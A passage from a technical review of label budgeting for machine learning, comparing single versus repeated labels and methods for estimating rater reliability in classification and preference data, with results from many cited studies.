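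In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used real raters' labels from datasets with several labels per item. With a budget of 12,000 labels, they compared labeling 12,000 items once each with labeling 4,000 items three times each and taking the majority vote. The four tasks were detecting offensive posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging the sentiment of reviews, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. The table shows average scores across the models they trained. Its last column gives the result for 12,000 items with the best labels available, which would have cost far more than the budget.

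| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, vote of three | 12,000 items, best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

The last column helps explain why single labeling did better. Replacing each single label with the best available one would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so label errors were lowering scores only slightly. A vote of three could recover only some of those points, and it left out two thirds of the items. Question answering scores varied a lot between runs, so the gap on that task alone could be chance, but single labeling was ahead in all 11 combinations of task and model that the team tested.

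Model size made no clear difference. On the three tasks that both models could do, the vote of three lost 0.8 to 1.6 points with FastText, a simple model that ignores word order, and 1.3 to 1.5 points with DeBERTa-XLarge, a pretrained model with 750 million parameters. Chen and colleagues did slightly better than single labeling when they saved a sixth of the budget for second and third labels on items that looked mislabeled, but choosing those items at random did worse.

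Covering more items also helps in search. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways to spend a fixed number of labels, each marking a passage as a good answer to a query. Retrievers trained on all the queries with one passage each ranked good answers higher than those trained on a quarter of the queries with four passages each. The extra labels for each query marked different passages, so they added new information rather than checking an earlier label.

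Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, found that a few heavily labeled items can still be useful alongside many single labels in natural language inference. One version of their model learned from 150,000 single labels. The other learned from 145,000 single labels and then from 500 items with ten labels each, used as soft labels. On 500 test items with 100 labels each, the second version agreed with the majority 64.6% of the time, against 57.8% for the first, and its probabilities were much closer to the actual distribution of labels.

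Part of the improvement may have come from training last on items that resembled the test items. The 500 items with ten labels came from the same collection as the test items, while the items with single labels came from another. Using 5, 10 or 20 labels per item made no meaningful difference, which fits this explanation. Training last on the same 500 items with one label each would be a cleaner test.

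The team also tried a budget of only 1,000 labels without mixing the two kinds of data. On one of the two test sets, training on 500 items with two labels each gave 61.4% agreement with the majority, and training on 1,000 items with one label each gave 60.2%, a difference of six test items. A majority vote of two labels is no more accurate than a single label, so if the gain is real, it must come from the soft labels.

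Developers can also buy better labels without repeats, for example from an expert. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on two kinds of label. Correct labels had a notional price of $1, and labels from a much smaller language model cost $0.10. Paying ten times as much for a much better label is realistic for repeats too, since a vote of ten independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is right 90% of the time.

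With $65, buying only weak labels was best and gave an average accuracy of 70%. With $257, the best mix reached 77%, with nine tenths of the labels weak but about half of the money spent on correct ones. With $4,097, buying only correct labels was best, and accuracy reached 87%. Larger budgets therefore favoured quality, while in Lin and colleagues' simulation they favoured quantity, probably because the errors were different. Lin and colleagues' raters erred at random, so their errors cancelled out as the data grew. A small language model is likely to make the same mistake on many similar items, and a larger model can learn that mistake as part of the task.

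### Why pretraining might replace some repeats

A pretrained model has already learned which texts resemble each other. Fine-tuning then mostly has to assign categories to these groups of texts, much as the learner in the senior-citizen example only has to place a cut-off. A random error on one item conflicts with the correct labels on similar items, and the model can fit those labels better by not fitting the error. A decision tree starts without such groups. It selects its splits from the labels alone, so a few errors can lead it to split on a feature that is unrelated to the category. Shimizu and Wakabayashi make a related point when they compare training in general to a majority vote over similar items.

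Nobody seems to have repeated all of Lin and colleagues' experiments with current models, but recent work provides some of the necessary numbers. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with about 395 million parameters to sort messages, for example by the department that should handle them. They started with messages and labels written by a language model, then made some of the labels wrong at random. With all 2,818 messages and the original labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Making 10% of the labels wrong had no detectable effect, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points when 20% were wrong and by 8.7 points when 40% were wrong.

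Khan and Misri also trained on fewer messages, which allows a rough comparison with repeated labeling. With 20% of labels wrong, the full set gives about 83.5%. Three labels per message would cover only a third of the messages, and they measured 82.7% with slightly more than a third and no added errors. So even if the votes removed every error, repeated labeling would do no better than single labeling here. The comparison is close to a tie, since single training runs can differ by a point or two.

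The argument depends on errors being random. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the category that the model was most likely to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors. Errors of this kind repeat across similar items, so the labels on those items no longer cancel them out. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, found a related pattern when they compared four kinds of error, at the same overall label quality, in maps drawn from satellite and aerial images. Randomly shifted labels did the least damage on all nine datasets where they made the comparison, while labels with coarse shapes, loose outlines or missing objects did more.

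Relabeling can correct such errors only if raters don't share them. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, had ten people sort 3,000 news articles by topic. The raters were right 74% of the time on average, yet all ten were wrong about 89 of the articles, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

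Pretraining also does not prevent a model from memorising wrong labels. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), BERT fitted more than 99.5% of its training labels after 15,000 steps, even on the smallest datasets, so it could fit wrong labels too. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), removing the items that an automatic check flagged as mislabeled and retraining raised the accuracy of image classifiers by 11.5 points on average across 22 settings with wrong labels. Removing the same number of random items changed accuracy by less than two points, so in those settings label quality mattered much more than the number of items.

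Prior knowledge may even strengthen the case for repeats, because it also makes new items less valuable. With 143 messages, Khan and Misri's pretrained model was already 74.3% accurate, while a simple word-counting classifier managed 52.6%. With all 2,818, the two were nearly equal. The pretrained model gained less from the additional messages, so it would lose less if the developer spent that money on checking labels. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* likewise found that BERT improved only modestly with more distinct items, while a model that reads text as images improved more. Shimizu and Wakabayashi suggested, based on BERT's flat results, that label quality matters more for a model with strong prior knowledge.

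Mallen and Belrose also found that larger models tended to need fewer labels. On a broad test of knowledge, about 1,000 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, although its earlier training may have made this test easy. With ten items, collecting three labels for each takes only 20 extra labels, and one uncorrected mistake makes up a tenth of the training data.

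## Learning from one label per item

Repeated labels are also worth buying because they help identify unreliable raters, as Lin and colleagues noted. Single labeling seems to rule this out, because no two raters judge the same item.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for estimating reliability comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make errors, even when nobody knows a patient's true answer.

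Their model assumes that every item has one true category. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities $\pi_{cs}$ that the rater gives label s to an item whose true category is c. These probabilities are the same for every item in a category. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) adds the assumption, which it describes as key, that raters err independently given the true category.

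If the developer knew the confusion matrices, they could easily find the most probable answer. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and two categories are equally common. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If the truth is A, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B, with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

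In practice, the developer needs the answers to measure the raters and the raters' reliability to infer the answers. Expectation maximization (EM) deals with this by alternating between the two. It starts from the majority vote on each item and estimates each rater's confusion matrix by counting:

$$\hat\pi_{cs} = \frac{\text{items in category } c \text{ that the rater labeled } s}{\text{all items in category } c \text{ that the rater labeled}}$$

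It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, as in the example, and counts again with the new probabilities. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a simpler version that keeps only the most probable answer for each item in each round.

With one label per item, the majority vote is that label. EM that starts from the majority vote therefore compares each rater with the rater's own labels, finds perfect agreement, and stops. More items would not help, because the Dawid–Skene model uses no information about the items except their labels. If half of all items belong to category A, a perfect rater and a rater who tosses a coin will both label about half of their items A.

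### Using the classifier as the reference

The items themselves contain the missing information. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, train a classifier on everyone's labels and score each rater against its predictions. Because the classifier learns from similar items that other raters labeled, its predictions can stand in for a second opinion. With one label per item, the method works as follows:

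1. Train a classifier on the labels as they are.
2. Have the classifier predict the category of every training item.
3. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix with the counting formula above, using the predictions as the true categories.
4. For each item, combine the label with the rater's confusion matrix to calculate the probability of each category.
5. Train the classifier again, with each item counting toward every category in proportion to its probability.

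The developer can repeat steps 2 to 5, but in the experiments two rounds of training were enough for large improvements.

Suppose two categories are equally common and the first classifier is right on 90% of items, with errors unrelated to the raters' errors. A perfect rater agrees with it 90% of the time and a coin-tosser 50% of the time. With 500 labels from each rater, chance typically moves these figures by only one or two percentage points, so the difference is obvious. With five labels each, the coin-tosser would agree with the classifier on at least four items almost a fifth of the time. In the second round, a label from the perfect rater counts as 0.9 of an example of the chosen category and 0.1 of the other, while a label from the coin-tosser counts as half an example of each.

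The classifier must not memorise its training labels, because its predictions would then match every rater's labels and all the raters would look perfect again. Pretrained models such as BERT also carry this risk.

### Where the 82.5% threshold comes from

Khetan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess error, which is how much more often the trained classifier is wrong than the best classifier the learner could have produced. For two categories, and with N = n × k labels in total, the bound is

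$$\text{excess error} \le \frac{C\sqrt{k}}{1-2\beta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ once N is large enough. C is a constant and V is the learner's VC dimension. β is the average probability that the weights in step 4 leave on the wrong category. The bound falls with the square root of the number of labels and rises with the learner's flexibility. Repeated labels have two opposite effects on it. They raise √k, because the budget covers fewer items, but they lower β, because several labels make each item's category more certain.

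When all raters have the same accuracy q and the estimates of q are accurate, a single label gives 1 − 2β = (2q − 1)², the signal measure from the earlier calculations. The table shows √k/(1 − 2β), the part of the bound that depends on how the developer divides a fixed budget, and lower values are better.

| Rater accuracy | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
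| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Single labeling gives the lowest bound on the error when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. It may still be better when raters are less accurate, because the threshold compares upper limits on the error, which can be far above the error itself. This bound also penalises noisy labels more heavily than Diochnos's guarantee does, under which single labeling is better at any accuracy when items are free.

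### Experiments with simulated and real raters

Single labeling also did best in experiments well below the threshold. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 raters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. In one test, each rater had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise guessed, for an average accuracy of only 28%. For a fixed number of labels, their method did best with one label per photo, but when they used ordinary EM to weight the labels, five per photo did better than one. Repeats were worth buying in this test only because ordinary EM needs them to find the reliable raters.

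With one label per photo, the method did almost as well as training with the raters' true confusion matrices. Its advantage over ordinary EM disappeared when each photo had many labels. The advantage was smaller when raters were experts on some categories and guessed on others, because such raters' confusion matrices are harder to estimate.

The team repeated the test on ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, 1,000 simulated raters and a budget of 1.2 million labels. They varied the number of labels per image from one to nine, and one label per image again gave the lowest error. However, they had to limit each rater's mistakes to ten possible categories, because about 1,200 labels per rater are far too few to fill in a table with a million entries.

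MS-COCO provided real labels from raters who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photo. With a budget of 35,000 labels, each being one rater's marks on one photo, single labeling was again best. Classifiers were also trained on all the available labels, about nine per photo, and compared by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted objects that are present with the share of present objects that the classifier finds. Majority votes gave 0.433, ordinary EM 0.447 and the new method 0.451, while training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512. With this many labels per photo, the choice of method affected the score much less than the errors left after combining the labels.

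### What the method needs

The method replaces repeated labels on each item with many labels from each rater, so in the identity n × k = R × m, k can be one as long as m is large. With 100 raters and 95% confidence, the formal guarantee applies only from about 48,000 labels per rater, though the method worked with 500 per rater in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A developer who hires thousands of people for a few labels each would have too little information about any of them.

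The method also requires each item to have a single true answer and raters to make different mistakes. If most raters share a mistake, the classifier can learn it too, and the few raters who notice the error will appear unreliable. The proof also assumes that items are assigned to raters at random. Otherwise, a rater who receives mostly hard items could look worse than one who receives easy ones.

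### Scoring raters on preference data

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same idea to comparisons of responses. Their method gives each rater a reliability η, the probability that the rater's label matches the correct preference. The language model in training takes the place of the classifier. When it learns with DPO, it implies a probability p that the response the rater picked is better. The probability that the label is correct is then

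$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training uses w as a soft label and updates each rater's estimated reliability to the average w of that rater's labels. The two estimates improve together during training, and no comparison needs a second rater.

For example, suppose the language model gives the rater's pick a probability of 20%. Ordinary DPO pushes this probability toward 100%, with a strength proportional to the gap of 0.8. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the gap shrinks to 0.49. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and the gap shrinks to 0.07. A surprising label from an unreliable rater therefore has very little effect, whereas in ordinary DPO surprising labels have the largest effect.

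Cao and colleagues tested this on labels from 227 raters in MultiPref, a preference dataset that records who gave each label. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses, correcting for the judge's bias toward long responses. For Mistral-7B, this win rate rose from 28.8% with ordinary DPO to 31.8%. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 36.7% to 41.1%.

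These gains may not come from telling raters apart. They are measured against ordinary DPO, but a version with one shared reliability for all 227 raters would also discount surprising labels. Cao and colleagues report their largest gain, 7.0 points for Mistral-7B, on data without rater identities, where they treated all labels as coming from one rater. That gain fell to 2.4 points when they started from a reliability of 0.99 instead of 0.9.

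There is better evidence that the method can measure reliability when labels are wrong at random. Cao and colleagues simulated two raters with two copies of a dataset and added more and more errors to one copy. The estimated reliability of that rater tracked the true value as it fell, while the estimate for the other rater stayed steady.

### Minority tastes and unreliable raters

The method assumes that every comparison has one correct preference, which errors obscure. For many comparisons there isn't one, as in the necklace example.

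Suppose eight of ten raters prefer detailed replies and two prefer short ones. The language model learns the majority's preference, so the other two raters disagree with it whenever length decides the comparison. This lowers their estimated reliability, so their labels get less weight and the model shifts further toward detailed replies. If length decides 30% of their comparisons, they look about as unreliable as raters who pick at random 60% of the time, even if they never make a mistake.

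The harm on these comparisons is small if the developer wants the majority view, but a developer who wants the spread of views loses the labels that show it. Average benefit also falls if the two raters care much more about length than the other eight do.

Cao and colleagues found that most MultiPref raters had high reliability scores, but a minority scored much lower because their labels were systematically inconsistent with the model's preferences. They interpreted these raters as noisy. A lasting difference in taste would also produce this inconsistency, and the scores cannot show whether a rater is noisy or has different taste.

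They don't answer this objection. The main limitation they discuss is that a language model that starts out far from people's preferences could make wrong labels look right. They do show individual labels that are almost certainly mistakes. In one example, the prompt asks only for a category number. The response marked as better gives the right number, then continues with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, while the rejected response adds only a short explanation. The method gives this label a 3.7% chance of being correct. But this prompt has a correct answer, and the example comes from the data without rater identities, so it isn't evidence of whether the low-scoring MultiPref raters were careless.

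*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has the same problem. It also weights labels by estimated reliability and, by design, gives less weight to "ambiguous or controversial comparisons". But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research showing that differences between raters often have structure and are not just noise.

A possible remedy is to score raters by their own consistency instead of their agreement with a model. A rater who always prefers short replies would then count as reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines a related measure, a ratio of rater inconsistency, as a check on whether recorded preferences are valid. But consistency alone is not enough, because a rater can repeat the same factual mistake.

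### Combining repeats or keeping them separate

A developer who has already bought several labels per item can combine each item's labels into one, by majority vote or with EM, or keep them separate, so that an item with three labels appears in training three times. With the logarithmic penalty, keeping them separate is equivalent to training on a soft label.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *To Aggregate or Not?* that separate labels are better when labels are very noisy or raters are few, and that combined labels are better otherwise. Simulations on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. Combining labels removes errors but leaves fewer labels to learn from. On two datasets with only two categories, combined labels tended to do better. Wei and colleagues explain that voting removes errors more effectively when there are two options, as in a comparison of responses.

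Their results with real raters support only half of the rule. On CIFAR-10 photos with about 50 labels each, of which fewer than a tenth were wrong, majority votes beat separate labels by 0.9 to 2 percentage points when 49 labels per photo were used. On photos with three labels each, of which 18% were wrong, the two approaches differed by at most a quarter of a point. Wei and colleagues interpret this as favoring separate labels, but their test gives a p-value of 0.71, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

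Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study a case in which split votes contain useful information. In their basic model, the chance that a rater chooses one category is a logistic function of the item's score, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. An item on which raters split evenly must therefore be close to the boundary between the categories. A majority vote discards this information because it gives a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split the same label.

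If the logistic formula is right, the variance of the estimated boundary falls in proportion to 1/k with k separate labels per item, but only 1/√k if those labels are reduced to a majority vote. Going from one label per item to 100 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 100 with separate labels and roughly 10 with majority votes. With many raters, the majority's choice is almost certain for most items, so only items near the boundary help to locate it, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

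Training on majority votes also makes the model overconfident, because it learns how often the majority picks a category rather than how often a single rater does. Its scores grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters per item. If a score triples from 1 to 3, the predicted probability rises from 73% to 95%, although individual raters are no more likely to agree. Training on votes is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants to predict the spread of views.

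Votes have an advantage when the formula is wrong, for instance because the developer treats raters as equally reliable when they are not. With separate labels, the mismatch between the formula and the raters' behaviour adds an error that varies from item to item. More labels on the same items cannot remove this error, so the variance stops improving as k grows. With votes, the variance continues to fall in proportion to 1/√k, because the majority's choice depends mainly on which side of the boundary an item lies. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, also describe majority voting as robust to a wrong model, unlike the Dawid–Skene method. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that all raters share the same boundary, so their result does not cover raters who want different things.

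In their experiments with real labels, separate labels gave fewer errors and more realistic probabilities on a dataset of 108 photos of two similar kinds of blue bird, with 39 labels per photo. The same was true of 441 CIFAR-10 photos on which at most 90% of raters agreed. On the full set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos, most of which had unanimous labels, using separate labels made little difference.

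Wei and colleagues instead found votes better on photos from the same collection, but they measured something different. They trained neural networks and counted errors against the correct category, so a dissenting label was simply wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained network and tested how well the classifiers predicted the raters' own labels, including the dissenting ones. Separate labels are therefore the more natural choice for predicting how people will judge, and votes are more natural when there is a correct answer and most raters know it.

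Estimating rater reliability can combine the advantages of both approaches. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reliability estimates become accurate as the data grow, training on all the labels with those estimates restores the faster 1/k improvement. This again requires raters to share one boundary, and the developer must have recorded who gave each label. A developer who keeps only the majority votes cannot recover the individual labels later. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with ImageNet, whose creators no longer have the individual labels.

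## Choosing between a repeat and a new item, one label at a time

Most of the designs so far give every item the same number of labels. A developer can instead buy labels one at a time, or in small batches, and decide after each purchase whether to repeat an item or label a new one. The natural approach is to estimate how much each possible label would improve the result and buy the most useful one, but the simplest version of this estimate undervalues repeats.

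### Looking one label ahead

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, study items that raters sort into two categories, A and B. They take the correct category to be the one that most of a large crowd would choose. Let θ be the share of the crowd that would choose A. Before any labels arrive, the developer treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), so any verdict has a 50% chance of being right. One label for A makes high values of θ more likely, and the chance that A is correct rises to

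$$\int_{0.5}^{1} 2\theta\,d\theta = 0.75$$

Suppose the developer now considers asking a second rater about the same item. Given the first label, the second rater will choose A with probability 2/3, which would raise the chance that A is correct to 0.875. With probability 1/3, the second rater will choose B, and the chance will fall back to 0.5. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.75$$

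A second label either confirms the verdict or creates a tie, so it cannot improve the verdict by itself, and its expected gain is zero. After a tie, a third label raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6875, a gain of 0.1875.

| Labels so far | Chance that the verdict is right | Expected gain from one more label | Larger of the two possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
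| A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| A, A | 0.875 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| A, A, B | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.125 |

Chen, Lin and Zhou prove that the expected gain is zero whenever one category is ahead. A developer who has a fixed set of items and looks only one label ahead will therefore label every item once and then have no reason to prefer one item over another for the next label. If the developer breaks ties by taking the first item on the list, that item receives the whole remaining budget. Breaking ties at random avoids this but does only slightly better than choosing every item at random.

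The zero is misleading because a second label can make a third one useful. The second label creates a tie one time in three, and a third label then adds 0.1875. Collecting a second label, and a third only if the first two disagree, uses 4/3 extra labels on average and gains 0.0625, or about 0.047 per extra label. Collecting three labels for every item gains only 0.031 per extra label, because it includes a third label even when the first two agree.

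A new item still gains 0.25 with its first label, so new items come first when they are free. If a new item costs as much as c labels before anyone judges it, the gain per label is 0.25/(c + 1). Breaking an existing tie is then better once c exceeds one third, but checking a single label is better only once c exceeds about 4.3. The earlier break-even price for a vote of three was much lower, about one label, because the signal measure squares a label's advantage over guessing, whereas this example counts right verdicts.

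Chen, Lin and Zhou solve this by ranking items on the larger of the two possible gains instead of the average, a rule they call optimistic. For an item with one label for A, agreement would add 0.125 and disagreement would subtract 0.25, so its score is 0.125. The score is always above zero and shrinks toward zero as an item collects labels, so every item eventually gets another label. They prove that the share of correct verdicts approaches 100% as the budget grows.

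They also tested a version of the rule that estimates each rater's reliability and chooses both the item and the rater. The test data had 800 pairs of sentences, and ten people had labeled each pair for whether the second sentence followed from the first. The rule reached 92% accuracy with an average of four labels per pair.

### Choosing labels to train a classifier

The optimistic rule uses only the labels. If the labels will be used to train a classifier, the items' features matter too, because a label on one item changes the predictions for similar items. Choosing items on this basis is called active learning. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the unlabeled item whose predicted label is least certain under the current classifier.

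*Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) let such methods choose labeled items as well and found that they often got stuck. An item near the boundary between two categories looks uncertain to the classifier even when all its labels agree. Another label then leaves the classifier unchanged, so the method picks the same item again. Choosing the label with the largest expected reduction in error can fail in the same way, because one more label on a well-labeled item has an estimated effect of zero, while a new item can appear to make the classifier worse in the short run.

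Their alternative, impact sampling, scores a possible label by how much it could change the classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the current majority votes.
2. Retrain it as if the item had just received a label for A, and again as if it had received one for B.
3. For each case, measure the share of predictions on other items that change.
4. Use the larger share as the item's score.

If an item has two labels for A and none for B, one label for B cannot change the majority. The algorithm calculates that changing it would take three, retrains the classifier with B as the item's label, and divides the resulting change by three. This gives a repeat some credit for the labels that might follow it.

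Lin and colleagues ran a simulation with 90 features, a budget of 1,000 labels and raters who were right 75% of the time. Impact sampling produced more accurate classifiers than uncertainty sampling or error reduction. With ten features, all the methods did about equally well. They also used real labels on 2,000 sentences that might state where someone was born, and impact sampling again did better. On 3,937 galaxy images, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

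Retraining makes the method slow. Choosing 1,000 labels for the sentences took more than seven hours, or about 26 seconds per label, roughly as long as a person takes to provide one. This test used a simple linear classifier, and retraining a large language model twice for every candidate would be impractical.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, avoid this cost by scoring all items with the predictions of one trained classifier. For an item with labels, the score is a weighted average,

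$$s = \frac{w_M\,p_M + \bar w\,\frac{1}{K} + \sum_j w_j\,p_j}{w_M + \bar w + \sum_j w_j}$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the item's current consensus category, $p_j$ is the probability implied by rater j's label, and K is the number of categories. The weights reflect how reliable the classifier and each rater seem to be, and $\bar w$ is the average rater's weight. For an unlabeled item, the sum over raters drops out and the classifier's favourite category takes the place of the consensus. The items with the lowest scores get the next labels.

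For example, suppose there are two categories, all weights are 1, and a rater's label implies an 80% probability for the chosen category. An unlabeled item scores (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 if the classifier is 70% sure about it. An item with one label scores (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.67 if the classifier is 70% sure of the same category as the rater, so the lower-scoring new item comes first. If the classifier is 70% sure of the other category, the labeled item scores (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.53, and the repeat comes first.

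Goh and Mueller compared ActiveLab with a method that labeled only new items. The task was to use a robot's sensor readings to predict which way it should turn, starting with 500 labeled items and 1,500 unlabeled ones. ActiveLab was at least as accurate at every label error rate, and its lead grew with the error rate. They conclude that relabeling seems vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. They note that this is contrary to the 2014 experiments by Lin and colleagues, which did not test an adaptive method.

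The two studies' findings differ less than this suggests. Goh and Mueller's classifier was a collection of decision trees, and decision trees also gained from repeats in the 2014 experiments. The two methods also used different scores to choose new items, so some of ActiveLab's lead may not come from relabeling.

Label errors can be especially harmful in active learning because the chosen items strongly influence the classifier. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) found that with moderate noise, a neural network trained on actively chosen items did worse than one trained on random items. In a first test, they set aside 20% of the budget to relabel randomly chosen items, which helped. Their full method targets labels that are likely to be wrong. Early in training, it favours items close to the boundary between categories, and later it gives more weight to items whose labels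 conflict with those of similar items.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 30% of labels wrong, this method eventually reached 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for random relabeling. By then, it had corrected 39% of the wrong labels, compared with 28% for ActiveLab and 11% for random relabeling. When only 10% of labels were wrong, the differences were minimal.

Forhad and Shi also simulated systematic confusions, such as labeling a 7 as a 1. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70.1% without relabeling, 74.2% with random relabeling, 83.7% with ActiveLab and 84.9% with their method. ActiveLab had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35, so the results support relabeling suspicious items more strongly than they support any one method of finding them.

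All these repeats came from the same simulated rater, whose errors were independent each time. Forhad and Shi argue that this makes asking the same rater again equivalent to asking a different one. Real raters can repeat their own mistakes, so the results are better evidence about repeats from different raters than about repeats from the same one.

### Choosing comparisons and raters

For comparisons, the developer can choose which two responses to show and who should judge them. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed a method for this called Crowd-BT. It adds a reliability η to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater, so the probability that a rater picks response i over response j is

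$$\eta\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores. A rater with η = 0.5 picks at random, and the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. If η is close to 0, the rater is usually wrong, and the model learns from the opposite of each pick.

Before each label, the algorithm considers every combination of two items and a rater. It calculates how far the answer is expected to shift its estimates of the two items' scores and the rater's reliability, then picks the combination with the largest total. A weight γ controls how much learning about the rater counts. In a simulation with γ = 0, accuracy rose quickly but later fell because unreliable raters had received many of the comparisons. With γ = 30, the algorithm used too many early labels to test raters. Values between 5 and 10 generally worked well, but 0 or 1 was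 best when nearly all raters were reliable, since there was little reason to test them.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues also compared fixed ways of allocating 4,000 labels to randomly chosen pairs from 100 items. The 100 simulated raters had an average reliability of two thirds. The table shows the percentage of all pairs that each method ordered correctly at its best setting.

| Pairs and labels per pair | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
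|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 84.9 | 95.5 |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80.4 | 89.4 |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.9 | 81.0 |

Single labeling was best for both methods. With one label per pair, Crowd-BT also estimated the raters' reliability almost as well as it did with 20. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was about 0.95 with one label and about 0.97 with 20. Each item appears in many pairs, so a rater's picks can be checked against the scores implied by everyone else's picks.

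The researchers then had 624 people judge which of two texts was harder to read, collecting 12,728 labels on 491 documents. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry and 67.0% for Bradley–Terry fitted to each pair's majority vote. With active selection, 3% of the labels were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. This is a modest result, because 90% of 69.8% is about 63% and a random order would get 50%.

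Texts have an accepted order of reading difficulty, so it makes sense to treat a rater who departs from it as unreliable. But when raters compare language model responses, a low η may again reflect minority tastes.

Unlike documents, most responses appear in only one or a few comparisons, so methods for reward models rely on features that responses share. Liu and colleagues review designs in which the developer chooses a batch of comparisons to maximize the total information about the reward model. One common criterion, D-optimality, uses the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which favors batches that cover many different features.

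Suppose, for example, that the developer starts with one unit of information about each of two unrelated features, and a comparison adds one unit about the first. The determinant doubles from 1 to 2, for a gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Repeating that comparison raises the determinant from 2 to 3, for a gain of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, while a new comparison that adds one unit about the second feature gains 0.69. The developer can therefore use the criterion to compare a repeat directly with a new comparison, and here the new one is better unless it costs at least about 1.7 times as much.

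Some designs also choose the rater, using a parameter for how closely each rater's picks follow the scores. Liu and colleagues point out that many of these designs assume a rater is equally expert on every kind of prompt. The calculations also rely on local approximations, and it remains uncertain how well these work for deep networks.

### Close pairs and split raters

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label tends to be most informative when each response has a nearly 50% chance of winning. A developer can therefore save money by skipping pairs whose winner is already predictable. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this in simulations with 100 items. Its method, which repeatedly pairs items with nearly equal estimated scores, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed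 more than 17,500 to do better.

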